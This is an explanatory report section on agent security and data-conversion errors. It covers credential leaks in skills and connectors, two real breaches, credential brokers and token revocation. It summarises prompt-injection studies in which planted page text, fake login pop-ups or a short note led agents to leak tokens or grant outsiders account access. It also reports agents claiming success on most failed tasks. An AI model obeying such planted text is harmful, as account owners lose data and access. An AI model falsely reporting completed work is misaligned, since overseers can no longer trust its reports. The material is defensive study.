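The vendor needs its copy of the token to provide the service, so that copy is not a leak in itself, but it becomes one if an intruder takes it. The other copies usually serve no purpose. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes an audit of a healthcare company's agent system that found keys in start-up scripts, in workspace settings files and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read.

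One mistake can leave copies of a token in several places. If the accounting service rejects a bill, the connector might put the failed request, including its token, into an error message. The software then writes the message to a log and returns it to the model. The company would have trouble finding and erasing every copy, especially those on other companies' computers, so it is usually easier to invalidate the token and issue a new one.

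### A log that only the model reads

Suppose a developer is debugging a connector and it prints the token. The host captures the printed text and adds it to the model's input. Although no person sees the text, the token has leaked under the definition above, because the model received it and doesn't need it to request a new bill. Chen and colleagues count such cases.

Few logs are read only by the model, though in a particular case a token in a log may never reach an unauthorised person and so may do no harm. Most companies use models that run on an AI provider's servers, so the token has left the company, and the provider may store the conversation. Anyone who can question the agent can also ask it to repeat what it read. One skill for Google's office software printed both an access token and the refresh token used to renew it, and Chen and colleagues confirmed in a sandbox that planted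 text could extract them.

The risk would be much smaller if the model ran on the company's own computer, kept no history and deleted the log after each task. The company would still be wise to replace the token, since that is much easier than proving that nobody copied it.

### Leaks in agent skills

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Many skills run directly on the user's computer, where they can read the same settings and credential files as the user. Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in their February 2026 snapshot of SkillsMP, a large public marketplace.

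The researchers searched the sampled code and instructions for signs that a skill handled credentials unsafely, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in a sandbox with Claude Code and traceable fake credentials, three times normally and three times with hostile text to process. Three of the researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously and decided whether each exposure was necessary, careless or malicious.

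In the sample, 520 skills (3.1%) had confirmed credential leaks, with 1,708 separate issues in total. Of these, 83 were malicious. One advertised weather forecasts but read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker. The other 437 leaked credentials through four kinds of careless mistake by their developers.

| Mistake | Issues | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|
| Printing secrets in logs, debugging output or responses | 1,007 | 352 |
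| Writing secrets into code, documentation or configuration files | 249 | 107 |
| Passing secrets in commands or web addresses | 110 | 77 |
| Leaving secrets in temporary files or command histories | 5 | 5 |

Printed output was the main route for leaks, accounting for 73.5% of the careless issues and 59% of all issues. Programmers have long printed values to check them, and this does little harm on their own screens. Agent software makes it riskier by feeding the printed text to the model.

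The researchers classified 283 of the 520 skills as leaking credentials in at least two of their three ordinary runs, without any hostile text. The other 237 leaked at most once in ordinary runs but at least once when they processed an attacker's text.

About 72% of the skills with secrets written into them came from projects whose change records mentioned an AI coding assistant. Chen and colleagues suggest that such assistants spread insecure habits, but the figure is weak evidence for this because they do not report how many of the safe skills came from AI-assisted projects.

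Deleting an exposed secret did not always remove it from public view. After the researchers reported the problems, the marketplace removed all the malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases of secrets in code. But the same secrets remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies of a project that do not automatically receive later deletions. A developer who accidentally publishes a key therefore has to cancel it with the service that issued it.

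### Leaks in MCP servers

The invoice agent's connectors are closer to the MCP servers studied in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The paper analysed the code of 10,655 servers from GitHub and public registries and reported a risk of leaking private information in 1,317 of them (12.4%).

Their program analyzed the servers' code without running the servers. It identified places where sensitive values enter the code, such as a file of passwords, and places where values can leave it, such as a log, a web request or a tool's result. Then it checked whether a value could travel from one to the other. It also flagged secrets written directly into the code.

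The 12.4% includes more than credential leakage as defined above, because it also covers personal data such as email addresses. Yan and colleagues also count a key in an outgoing request header as a leak, such as the Brave API key that one server sends. Programs commonly identify themselves to a service this way, and if the key goes only to the service that issued it, the exposure is necessary for the task.

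Most of the findings concerned logs. The rule for printing or logging secrets matched 1,110 servers, while the rule for sensitive data flowing into a web request matched 43 and the rule for sensitive data flowing into a tool's result matched 10. The paper warns that MCP can carry secrets to the model without any visible request in the code, but its counts suggest that the program found this route in few servers. The logging cases would be more serious on hosts that also pass printed output to the model.

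Yan and colleagues examined 200 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed 192. They also report finding no missed leaks, but their sample didn't include servers that the program passed as safe, so the true number of leaks could be higher.

### From risky code to real losses

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can check thousands of programs for paths a secret could take, but it cannot show that a path is ever used. The debugging option that the path depends on may be off, the key may have expired, or the log may be on a computer nobody else can reach.

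Sandbox tests give better evidence because the researchers observe a marked credential leaving its proper place. The tests can still miss a leak that occurs only after several days or under an unusual setting. Chen and colleagues, for example, stopped each run after 120 seconds. They called 89.6% of the affected skills exploitable because a fake credential became accessible in their tests, so the figure does not measure thefts of real credentials.

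Careless handling of secrets was also common before agents. Kenney and colleagues cite the security vendor GitGuardian, which counted about 23.8 million secrets in code published on GitHub during 2024. Evidence of actual losses has to come from reported breaches, but companies report only those they discover and choose or have to disclose.

### The Vercel breach

In April 2026, Vercel, a company that hosts websites and web applications, disclosed that an intruder had entered its internal systems. The attack began at Context.ai, a small company that sold AI tools. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the company's Office Suite helped people make presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could let AI agents act in their other applications. The service held OAuth tokens for those applications to give the agents access.

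The two companies' statements give this sequence:

1. At least one Vercel employee signed up for the Office Suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai says that Vercel's settings appear to have permitted such a broad grant.
2. An intruder entered the part of Amazon's cloud where Context.ai ran the product. Context.ai detected this in March and closed the environment, but it now believes that the intruder had already taken some users' tokens.
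3. The intruder used a stolen token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, which provides its email and documents, and took over the employee's account there.
4. That account gave access to the employee's Vercel account. From there the intruder reached internal systems and read customers' environment variables, which are settings that often include keys and passwords.

According to Vercel (2026), the intruder read variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive". Marking a variable as sensitive prevents anyone from reading it back. Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a small number of additional accounts. It told customers to replace exposed keys before deleting their projects, because a stolen key may still give access to another service after the project is deleted. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

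Trend Micro, a security company, traces the intrusion back to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February. Neither company's statement mentions this.

The intruder took tokens from a server and used them directly. Neither account involves prompt injection, so a model that resisted every hostile instruction would have made no difference. The AI product mattered because it had led people to grant broad permissions and then stored the tokens in one place. Context.ai also says that Vercel was not its customer. One employee's consent was enough to connect the two companies, and an administrator at Vercel could have prevented the connection by requiring approval for new applications.

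### The Salesloft Drift breach

A larger breach in 2025 followed much the same pattern. Companies put Drift, an AI chat agent then owned by Salesloft, on their websites and connected it to services such as Salesforce, where they kept customer records. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports that intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' OAuth tokens. Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into either system.

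*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruders used the tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Tokens for Drift's email connection also gave the intruders access to a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

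Larsen and colleagues believe the intruders mainly wanted more credentials. The intruders searched the exported records for passwords and keys to other cloud services. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, which customers had pasted into support requests. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. The invoice company's mailbox could contain similar secrets, so a thief with only the mailbox token might also gain access to other services.

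### How a credential broker works

A credential broker holds the credential and adds it to approved requests, so the model never sees it. The simplest kind is a small program that runs alongside the agent. In *Caging the Agents*, the agent sends an ordinary request to this program, which adds the credential, forwards the request and returns the answer. The program also limits the number and size of requests and the addresses they can reach.

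Jin and colleagues describe a more restrictive broker, CapSeal, which gives the agent permission for one narrow kind of action at a time. With the invoice agent, it would work like this:

1. An administrator stores the accounting token in the broker. The agent's prompt, files and settings contain no copy.
2. The agent opens a session. The broker asks the operating system which program is calling, so another program cannot simply claim to be the agent.
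3. The agent asks for permission to create bills. It names the stored token it wants to use and the exact address in the accounting service, but does not receive the token.
4. The broker compares this with the company's policy. It can allow the request, refuse it or require extra approval. If it allows it, it returns a handle, a reference that works only in this session, for this kind of action, and for a limited time and number of uses.
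5. The agent sends the handle with the paper merchant's invoice data. The broker checks the address and whether the data has the permitted fields. A sequence number, a timestamp and a random number that works once prevent someone from recording the request and sending it again.
6. The broker adds the token, sends the request to the accounting service and removes any credentials from the reply. It then passes the reply to the agent and records the action in a log designed to reveal tampering.

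A thief who copied the handle from a chat history could not use it from another computer. The company can also replace the token in the broker without changing the agent.

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent its credentials directly. In scripted tests where a prompt asked for the API key, both other systems exposed it every time and CapSeal never did. CapSeal's broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request. In another test, none of the three systems used a credential at a forbidden address or for a forbidden command when asked to, so this test gives no evidence that CapSeal prevents misuse better than the other two.

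### A test of a commercial vault

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues, who work for Corvic, tested the company's Corvic Security Vault, a broker already in commercial use. The vault gives the agent's code a list of connector names. When the code sends a request to a connector's registered address, the vault adds the credential without exposing it to the code.

The researchers ran two experiments, one with a connector for GitHub and one for FRED, an economic data service. They defined the expected result of each check beforehand and included a request that had to succeed, because otherwise a sandbox with no internet connection would have looked secure.

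| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted requests work | Ask GitHub for the connected account's details, with no credential in the code | GitHub accepted the request |
| The code cannot read the credential | Search 20 environment variables, 12 common file locations and the request headers | No credential found |
| The credential goes only to its own service | Contact three services that echo back what they receive, and unrelated APIs | No credential arrived |
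| The code has no other cloud identity | Contact two addresses from which cloud machines obtain credentials | Both attempts timed out |

All 16 security checks had the expected result, but the FRED connector did not work. It was set up to send the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the web address. The request failed without exposing the key.

Sixteen checks by the vault's maker show that the design can work, but Kenney and colleagues say they are not a certification. The checks did not cover redirects, in which a service directs the caller to another address. A badly designed broker might send the credential there too. They also did not cover OAuth token renewal, agents that use a browser, or a registered service that an attacker has taken over.

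### Harmful requests through a broker

An agent that never sees a key can still ask the broker to do something harmful, as in the example of the unpaid bills. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge this when they rate eight threats, by their own judgement, on a scale up to 25. They estimate that the vault reduces the threat from a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, and the threat from prompt injection from 25 to 12. They estimate a smaller reduction, from 20 to 15, for a connector with excessive permissions, because a token that can delete records can still delete them when it is stored in a vault.

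A broker like CapSeal can reduce this risk by restricting each handle. If the invoice agent's handle only lets it create bills, the agent cannot use it to change a supplier's bank details. But the broker could not detect that a bill for 12,500 euros should have been for 1,250, since both amounts have the permitted form. The company would still need narrow scopes, rules about the values, and employee approval for risky actions.

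A broker also collects many secrets in one place. Jin and colleagues call it a high-value target, and their security claims don't cover attackers who have full control of its computer. In the Context.ai and Drift breaches, intruders took tokens that the vendors' systems had to keep available for the products to work. Hiding the tokens from the models would not have prevented the thefts. If a vendor runs the broker, the company should ask how the vendor separates and encrypts its customers' tokens, and how quickly it can cancel them all.

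### Token lifetime and revocation

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests a token lifetime of about five minutes, after which the agent must request a new token. If the company has withdrawn the agent's access, the request fails. Each renewal adds some delay, which matters more for an agent that makes many small requests.

Revocation cancels a token before it expires, but it may not take effect right away. Some tokens contain everything a service needs to check them, so the service never contacts the issuer and will accept a revoked token until it expires. If the service instead checks each token with the issuer, revocation takes effect immediately, but each check adds a network request. The same paper describes tokens that refer to the token they came from. With these, a company could cancel the access of one agent and every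 helper it had passed its authority to, but checking a token takes longer as the chain of tokens grows.

The Drift breach shows the limits of both methods. The intruder first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and copied the support cases on 17 August, in just over three minutes. Even a five-minute token would have lasted long enough to copy them. It would have expired during the days of preparation, but The Hacker News reports that the intruders also stole refresh tokens, which can be used to get new access tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, three days after the theft.

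Another option is to tie a token to a cryptographic key that the caller must prove it holds. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) names two standards for this, mutual TLS and DPoP. A copy of the token from a log would then be useless on its own. The protection fails if an attacker can also steal the key, for instance because a vendor stores the token and key together.

Revoking a token does not undo what it has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token may have created another token or authorised a job that no longer checks it. If a thief used the accounting token to schedule a weekly export of all bills, the export might continue after the company revoked the token. The company therefore also has to look for new tokens, scheduled jobs and forwarding rules created while the thief had access.

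Agents give companies more reasons to revoke access than employees do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the end of a task, a change of model or prompt, a removed tool, unusual requests and a detected injection, as well as a leaked credential. It recommends suspending or retiring an agent's identity rather than deleting it, so the company can still find out what the agent did. Some companies also rotate their credentials, replacing them on a schedule whether or not anyone suspects a leak. Cloudflare began doing this weekly for the services connected to its Salesforce account.

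### Agents that log in through web pages

An agent that downloads invoices from a supplier's website may need a password, or a browser in which an employee has already signed in, instead of an API token. Either one often lets the agent do everything the employee can do on the site, because web logins rarely have narrow scopes like those of API tokens.

If the model knows the password, an attacker can steal it with a fake login page. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by copying ordinary web pages and adding a pop-up that presented logging in as a necessary step. The pop-up's button led to a login page that the attacker controlled. Although the attacker did not know the user's task or which model the agent used, the attack obtained sensitive information in an average of 86% of attempts across the models tested and 79% across different agent designs.

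These rates apply once an agent has reached a copied page, and the test does not measure how often agents would reach one. The agents had also received the user's personal information as background to the task. Still, the decision is difficult for a model because many genuine sites require a login before showing an invoice. People fall for fake login pages for similar reasons.

One response is to let a single agent handle passwords. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) instructs such an agent to type passwords only into login fields and never to repeat them. Fewer models then see a password, but that agent must still recognise fake pages and follow its instructions under attack. Ordinary software protects passwords more reliably if it fills in each one only at the web address for which the company saved it, because it would leave the field empty on even a convincing copy of the site.

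Signing in on the agent's behalf keeps the password out of the model's text, but the agent can still use the signed-in browser to give outsiders access. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, asked agents to summarise a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page said that an access review was blocking the export and told the reader to choose the default positive option. The agents followed a link and approved an outside program's request for access to the account. In a second scenario, they registered an outside web address to receive the account's billing events.

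With Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, the unauthorised action went through in all 73 attacks. The agents never attempted it in the 92 runs where harmless text replaced the note. When Haiku was told that only the user's task could authorise access, 7 of 10 attacks on the access page still succeeded. In a real service, such an approval could give the attacker a new token, which might keep working after the agent's session ended and even after the employee's password was changed.

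Hossen then moved the check to the service. Before the agent started, the service received a list of the access grants and web addresses that the user's task allowed, and it rejected everything else. The agents still sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attacks, and the service blocked every one. It also accepted the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it. These results come from a test site that Hossen built. A supplier's website would have to support these lists before the invoice company could benefit.

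The test site also did not ask for a second confirmation, such as a code on the employee's phone. Requiring one would stop an agent that cannot read the phone. A code sent by email would be less useful here because the invoice agent can read the mailbox. Hossen cites an attack on a commercial AI browser in which a comment on a public page led the agent to fetch a one-time password from the user's email and post it in a reply.

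## Errors in translating data between formats

An agent can enter the wrong amount even when its credentials are safe and its mailbox contains no malicious messages. If the paper merchant bills 1.250,00 euros (one thousand two hundred and fifty) and the agent enters 1.25, the accounting service will accept the bill because 1.25 is a valid number. This is a silent data error, a wrong value that passes every automatic check and is recorded as correct.

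Silent data errors are harder to notice than crashes or rejected records. If the program crashes, or the accounting service rejects an invoice because the date is missing, for instance, the work is delayed, but an employee finds out and can enter the invoice by hand. An attack can also put a wrong value in the books, but a silent error can do so without anyone intending it, and the company may not discover it until the merchant asks for the rest of the money.

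### Format and meaning

Two services agree on format if one sends records with the fields and types that the other accepts, and on meaning if both also interpret each value the same way. Software can check the format by comparing a record with the schema, but the schema alone rarely shows whether a value means what it should.

In Larsen and Moghaddam's weather example, if 18.5 °C goes into the Fahrenheit field as 18.5 instead of 65.3, the record passes the schema check, but the temperature is wrong because 18.5 °F is −7.5 °C. Similar mistakes are possible in the paper merchant's invoice.

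| On the invoice | Correct value | Silent error | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.250,00 | 1250.00 | 1.25 | The agent treats the point as a decimal point |
| 03/04/2026 | 2026-04-03 | 2026-03-04 | The merchant writes the day first, and the agent assumes the month comes first |
| EUR | EUR | USD | The agent fills in the company's usual currency |

Whether an error goes undetected can depend on chance. If the merchant had dated the invoice 13/04/2026, the accounting service would have rejected the date, because reading the month first gives a month of 13.

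Language models now rarely get the format wrong, but they often get values wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents into a given schema. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, produced a valid record 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were correct, and only 46.9% of its records were correct in every field. The best model on ordinary text got 83.0% of values right, while the best on text extracted from page images, which is closer to a scanned invoice, got 67.2%.

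These scores are strict, since a model that wrote "United States" where the answer was "American" got no credit, and the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. Even so, the gap between valid records and correct ones is large. *LLMStructBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in the DeepSeek-R1 models. The smallest model often left out required fields, which a schema check would catch. The larger models didn't, but even the largest gave at least one wrong value in about half of the tests. A larger model may therefore make fewer errors that software can detect without making fewer that go unnoticed.

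### The field boundary experiment

Falcão and colleagues compared direct conversion with generated adapters. They collected the boundaries of 222 real farm fields and asked models to convert them from a format used by the tractor maker John Deere to GeoJSON, a common format for map data.

The researchers prepared four versions of the task. The first required only the boundary. The second added the field's identifier, the third added its area in hectares, and the fourth asked for the area in acres, which required converting units. They report results for 12 open models of up to 70 billion parameters, with three runs each and about 64,000 model calls in total. They measured pass@1, the share of records for which the model's first attempt exactly matched the expected answer. The table shows the averages for the best model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, and for Llama 3 70B.

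| Required output | Qwen, direct | Qwen, generated | Llama, direct | Llama, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary only | 0.997 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| With identifier | 0.995 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| With area in hectares | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| With area in acres | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.01 |

Qwen did better with direct conversion as long as it only had to move and rearrange values. Most other models did much worse, although the researchers had chosen models that scored well on a standard programming test. Several improved as the task became more complicated, apparently because they kept copying extra fields that did not belong in the output of the simplest version.

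When the area had to be converted to acres, every model failed on every record with direct conversion. Qwen's generated adapters still worked three quarters of the time, because the model only had to write the multiplication in code and the computer carried it out. Across all versions of the task, 92% of the failures of Qwen's adapters came from code that ran without errors but produced the wrong output.

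### How wrong the wrong answers were

The score of zero does not show how large the errors were. In the first run on the acres version, the researchers noticed that many answers differed from the expected ones only in the last decimal places. They traced this to their dataset, where repeated conversions had reduced the numbers' precision. After they rebuilt the dataset with a single conversion and reran the test, direct conversion still scored zero. They do not report how far the new answers were from the correct ones, so it is unclear how many were rounding differences and how many were serious mistakes.

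Lost precision probably explains much of the result. Qwen converted every record correctly when the area stayed in hectares, so the errors were almost certainly in the acre values. The expected values can have 17 digits, and a model that converts directly has to produce all of them without a calculator. The first four digits would be enough for a farmer, but an answer with only those correct would fail the test.

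The expected answers may also contain mistakes. The example printed in the paper pairs an input of about 0.0922 hectares with an expected area of about 0.2479 acres, but 0.0922 hectares is about 0.2277 acres. This example is probably not typical of the final dataset, because otherwise correct code could not have matched so many of the answers. However, in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) found major errors in the supposedly correct answers of every public dataset of this kind that they studied.

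On an invoice, a difference in the sixteenth digit disappears when the accounting service rounds to the nearest cent, but a 9% error on a bill for 1,250 euros is more than 110 euros. Fraunhofer IESE, where Falcão and colleagues work, now says that direct conversion cannot reliably do precise arithmetic. The institute's conversion software checks the syntax of the model's output and tries again if it is invalid, but this would not catch a wrong area.

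### Ten scenarios with commercial models

Larsen and Moghaddam tested six commercial models on ten conversion tasks, with three runs each. They accepted numbers within 0.01 of the expected answer to allow for rounding. Generated adapters had an average pass@1 of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for direct conversion.

| Task | Direct | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| New version of a weather service | 0.56 | 0.78 |
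| Sensor readings from Celsius to Fahrenheit | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Written dates to seconds since 1970 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Measurements renamed to fit a standard | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| All types of difference combined | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Readings combined from several sensors | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Four simpler tasks, each | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The models almost always found the right fields, scoring at least 0.98, and most failures came from wrong values in those fields. On average, 95% of the values were correct with direct conversion and 97% with generated adapters. The pass@1 scores are much lower because a record contains several values and fails if any of them is wrong.

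When converting units directly, GPT-4o and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast got the sensor readings right in every run, while GPT-5 and the version of Grok that reasons step by step failed every time. Larsen and Moghaddam suspect that the reasoning models overthink simple arithmetic. But a calculation error would be less likely to recur in every run, so these models may instead have interpreted the task differently from the researchers, who wrote the expected answers by hand.

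The difference between 0.83 and 0.77 is weak evidence that generated adapters are more accurate, because it comes from ten tasks and three runs. Neither experiment tested an adapter's main advantage, which is that a company can reuse the code. Falcão and colleagues asked for new code for every field, and Larsen and Moghaddam scored each task on its own sample data.

In regular use, the two methods would produce different patterns of error. If direct conversion got 1% of invoices wrong, a company with a thousand invoices a month would have about ten unpredictable errors a month. An adapter that misread decimal commas would get every invoice in that format wrong, but a programmer could find the mistake with one test and fix it permanently. For invoices in a stable format, this ease of correction is a better reason to prefer a generated adapter than the small difference in accuracy. The adapter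 also keeps hostile text away from the model.

### Validation and voting

Larsen and Moghaddam's system has three layers of protection. It first checks that the converted record matches the target schema and that the model's reported confidence is high enough. If the record fails, the system prompts the model three times to identify corresponding fields and takes a majority vote. If that also fails, it applies fixed rules that match fields with similar names and convert a few common units.

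An unconverted temperature of 18.5 would pass the schema check, so voting would begin only if the model reported low confidence. Even then, voting would probably not help, because it decides which fields correspond, and the model had already matched the two temperature fields correctly. The three layers made little difference to overall accuracy. In the sensor task, they raised GPT-5.2's score by 0.33 with direct conversion and lowered GPT-5's by 0.33 with generated code. Each score came from three runs, so each change reflects a single run.

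A company could instead have the model read every invoice three times and compare the values. If each reading were correct 90% of the time and the errors were independent, at least two of the three readings would be correct about 97% of the time. But the errors would often not be independent. If the model wrongly reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March, it will probably do so all three times, and comparing the values will not reveal the error. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) warns that its own calculations do not automatically apply when agents share a model and make the same mistakes. Using models from different developers might help with misread digits, but it would not make the date less ambiguous.

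### A best-effort answer or none

The last layer of Larsen and Moghaddam's system always returns an answer. They argue that a failed conversion in working software is worse than a best-effort one. This is reasonable for a weather display, where an approximate reading may be more useful than a blank screen and the next reading will soon replace it.

Letting an AI agent guess how to translate unclear data is a poor choice for accounts. A wrong guess may cause the company to pay the wrong amount and report the wrong tax, whereas an employee can enter a rejected invoice by hand in a few minutes. Matching fields by similar names is especially risky because an invoice may have a "net total", a "tax total" and a "total due", and a rule that picked the wrong one would still produce a valid bill.

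The agent can set a doubtful invoice aside and continue with the next one, or save it as a draft with the uncertain field marked, so the company does not have to stop all work or accept every guess. The fallback is useful if the record shows that the system used it. Otherwise, a guess could look the same as a checked value once it is in the books.

### Tests of newer models

The models in both experiments are now old, and no directly comparable results exist for the latest ones. The closest tests involve longer tasks. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents, such as accounting ledgers, from 52 fields of work. They asked each model to make a change, such as converting the amounts to euros, and then to undo it, and they compared the result with the original. After ten such round trips, the three best models, Gemini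 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average.

Most round trips preserved the content almost perfectly, but a few lost ten percentage points or more, and these accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the best models mainly kept it but introduced errors. Such errors are harder to detect than deletions, since counting the lines in a ledger reveals a missing payment but not a changed one.

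*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on work closer to the invoice agent's job, using 47 simulated applications. The test comes from Zapier, which sells connections between business applications. It grades agents only on the data they leave behind, not on what they report. In April 2026, no model completed even 10% of the tasks, which Zapier had deliberately made difficult. But on simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%.

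The leading models have improved quickly since then. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* lists Gemini 4 Neon at 65% on finance tasks, and the best scores in the other five business areas range from 43% to 68%. Artificial Analysis runs a separate evaluation, *AutomationBench-AA*, which gives partial credit for each completed objective if the agent breaks no rules. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a top score of 48.6% in July, and Gemini 4 Neon now scores 79.3%.

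Many of the remaining errors probably have little to do with arithmetic, because an agent can run code to multiply two numbers. In one of Zapier's examples, the agent has to convert a deal worth 120,000 euros into dollars using a spreadsheet that lists two exchange rates, 1.10 from 10 January and 1.30 from 25 January. The newer rate is correct and gives 156,000 dollars. An agent that uses the older rate will multiply correctly but store 132,000 dollars, which is also a valid amount. The same task includes three customers with nearly identical names, so the agent could also update the wrong record.

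Agents often fail to notice such mistakes. When Shepard and Salimans examined the failures of the leading models in April, agents using Claude Opus had reported success in 72% of their failed cases, compared with 84% for GPT-5.4 and 91% for Gemini. Newer models may do better, but a company should not treat an agent's message that all invoices are entered as evidence that they are.

### Errors over several steps

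Data often passes through more than one conversion. One agent might read the merchant's invoice, a second copy it into a budget system, and a third use the budget to prepare a report. If each step is correct 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are correct is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 73%. More than a quarter of the records would contain an error, even though the accuracy of each step might seem acceptable.

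The actual share of invoices that come through correctly depends on whether the steps fail on the same ones. It could be as high as 90% if the same difficult invoices fail at every step, but it is 70% if no invoice fails at more than one step.

The calculation also treats every error as equally serious. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, a 2026 paper on dividing work among agents, used a similar formula and got results that looked implausible. It concluded that treating errors as equally serious was probably at fault, because one wrong fact in a long text does not usually ruin the whole task. Similarly, a misspelt item description on an invoice does little harm compared with a wrong total.

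Content loss over many round trips can differ considerably from an estimate based on one. In Laban and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 96.8% of the content after one round trip. If it had lost the same proportion each time, it would have kept about 72% after ten, but it kept 80.9%. A short test is also a poor guide to how models compare. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 kept 91.5% and 91.1% after one round trip, but 48.3% and 64.1% after ten.

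### Units in the schema and round trips

One remedy is to make the schema require units as well as numbers. The accounting service could require a currency code with each amount, and a weather service could require a unit with each temperature. Ordinary software could then do the conversion with a fixed formula. A label does not help if the model still does the arithmetic itself. In Falcão and colleagues' data, the unit "ha" appeared beside each area, and direct conversion still scored zero. A model can also copy 18.5 correctly but attach the wrong unit.

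A schema can also limit the range of a value, which would catch a temperature of 650 degrees. A range limit would not catch an incorrect reading of 18.5 °F, because that temperature is possible. It would catch an incorrect bill for 1.25 euros only if the company set a minimum that also blocked genuine small bills.

In a round-trip check, software converts the result back to the original format and compares the two. This works well for catching lost fields and random errors, but it misses any mistake that the return trip reverses. For example, the data still matches if the model copies 18.5 unchanged in both directions when it should have converted it, or if it swaps the day and month on the way out and swaps them again on the way back. Laban and colleagues had to confirm that their models were attempting the changes, because a model that did nothing would have had a perfect score.

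The check is much stronger if a tested program, rather than the same model, converts the data back. The program would turn 18.5 °F into −7.5 °C, which doesn't match the original 18.5 °C. This is useful when a company has a reliable converter in only one direction.

### Control totals

Accountants have long compared the sum of a batch of records before and after a transfer. If the company sends invoices for 1,250.00, 480.00 and 96.50 euros, the new bills should add up to 1,826.50. If the first one becomes 1.25, the total is 577.75, and the company knows something is wrong. The company can also count the records to check whether any are missing. Shepard and Salimans found that agents given a list of twelve emails often handled only some of them and then summarised the work as if they had finished.

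A total used to check the agent's readings must come from another source. If the agent misreads 1.250,00 and then adds up its own readings, its total will contain the same error as the transferred data, so the two will match. A mailbox of PDF invoices has no total, but a supplier's monthly statement, which lists its invoices, can provide one.

Software can also catch some errors by checking an invoice's arithmetic. Suppose the merchant's invoice shows a net amount of 1.050,42, tax of 199,58 and a total of 1.250,00. A program that ignored the commas and treated the points as decimal points would read these as 1.05042, 19958 and 1.25. The first two do not add up to the third, so the check would reveal the mistake. It would not reveal a wrong date or currency, because neither affects the sum.

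*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* distinguishes errors that a step inherits from errors that it creates. A check on incoming data can stop only the inherited ones, so if three agents handle an invoice in turn, the company should compare the final record with the original, not just check what each agent receives.

### Sampling and review by people

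An employee can compare a random sample of bills with the original invoices. This works very well when an adapter makes the same mistake every time, because the first affected invoice in the sample will show the error. It is less effective against occasional errors. If 1% of bills are wrong, a sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including one, and the employee would have to check about 300 for a 95% chance. A random sample is still a good way to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, which the company cannot learn from the agent's own reports.

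To correct individual errors, employees need to check the fields most likely to be wrong. Goh and Mueller of the software company Cleanlab developed CONSTRUCT, which uses a language model to score how trustworthy each field is. It sends the model five requests, each with different instructions, and combines the answers. In their example, an invoice for 1,530.00 dollars is dated February 12, 2024, but the extracted record gives the amount as 1530.50 and the date as 31 February. CONSTRUCT scores the amount 0.16 and the date 0.03, while the supplier and the currency score 0.99 and 0.98. An ordinary calendar check would also have caught the impossible date, but the wrong amount is a silent error.

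Goh and Mueller say that such scores let teams check 1% to 5% of cases by hand and leave the rest to the model. In their tests on four datasets, CONSTRUCT found errors more reliably than the existing methods they compared it with. This result comes from the method's developers. A company would have to measure how many errors remain among its high-scoring invoices before it stopped checking them.

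A second model given only the same invoice also has no more information than the first. It can detect that 1530.50 does not match the text, but it cannot determine whether 03/04/2026 means 3 April or 4 March. The company can find out by checking the merchant's earlier invoices for a day later than the twelfth, which would show whether the day or the month comes first. It can also ask the merchant once and save the answer as a rule for that merchant.

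## Technical debt in agent-built integrations

An adapter that converts every invoice correctly today can still become expensive to maintain. The mailbox, the accounting service, the connectors and the model will all change, and each time someone has to find out what the adapter relied on. This is harder when the adapter was built with an agent, because a developer can get a working one in an afternoon without recording anything about it.

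### Debt, bugs and upkeep

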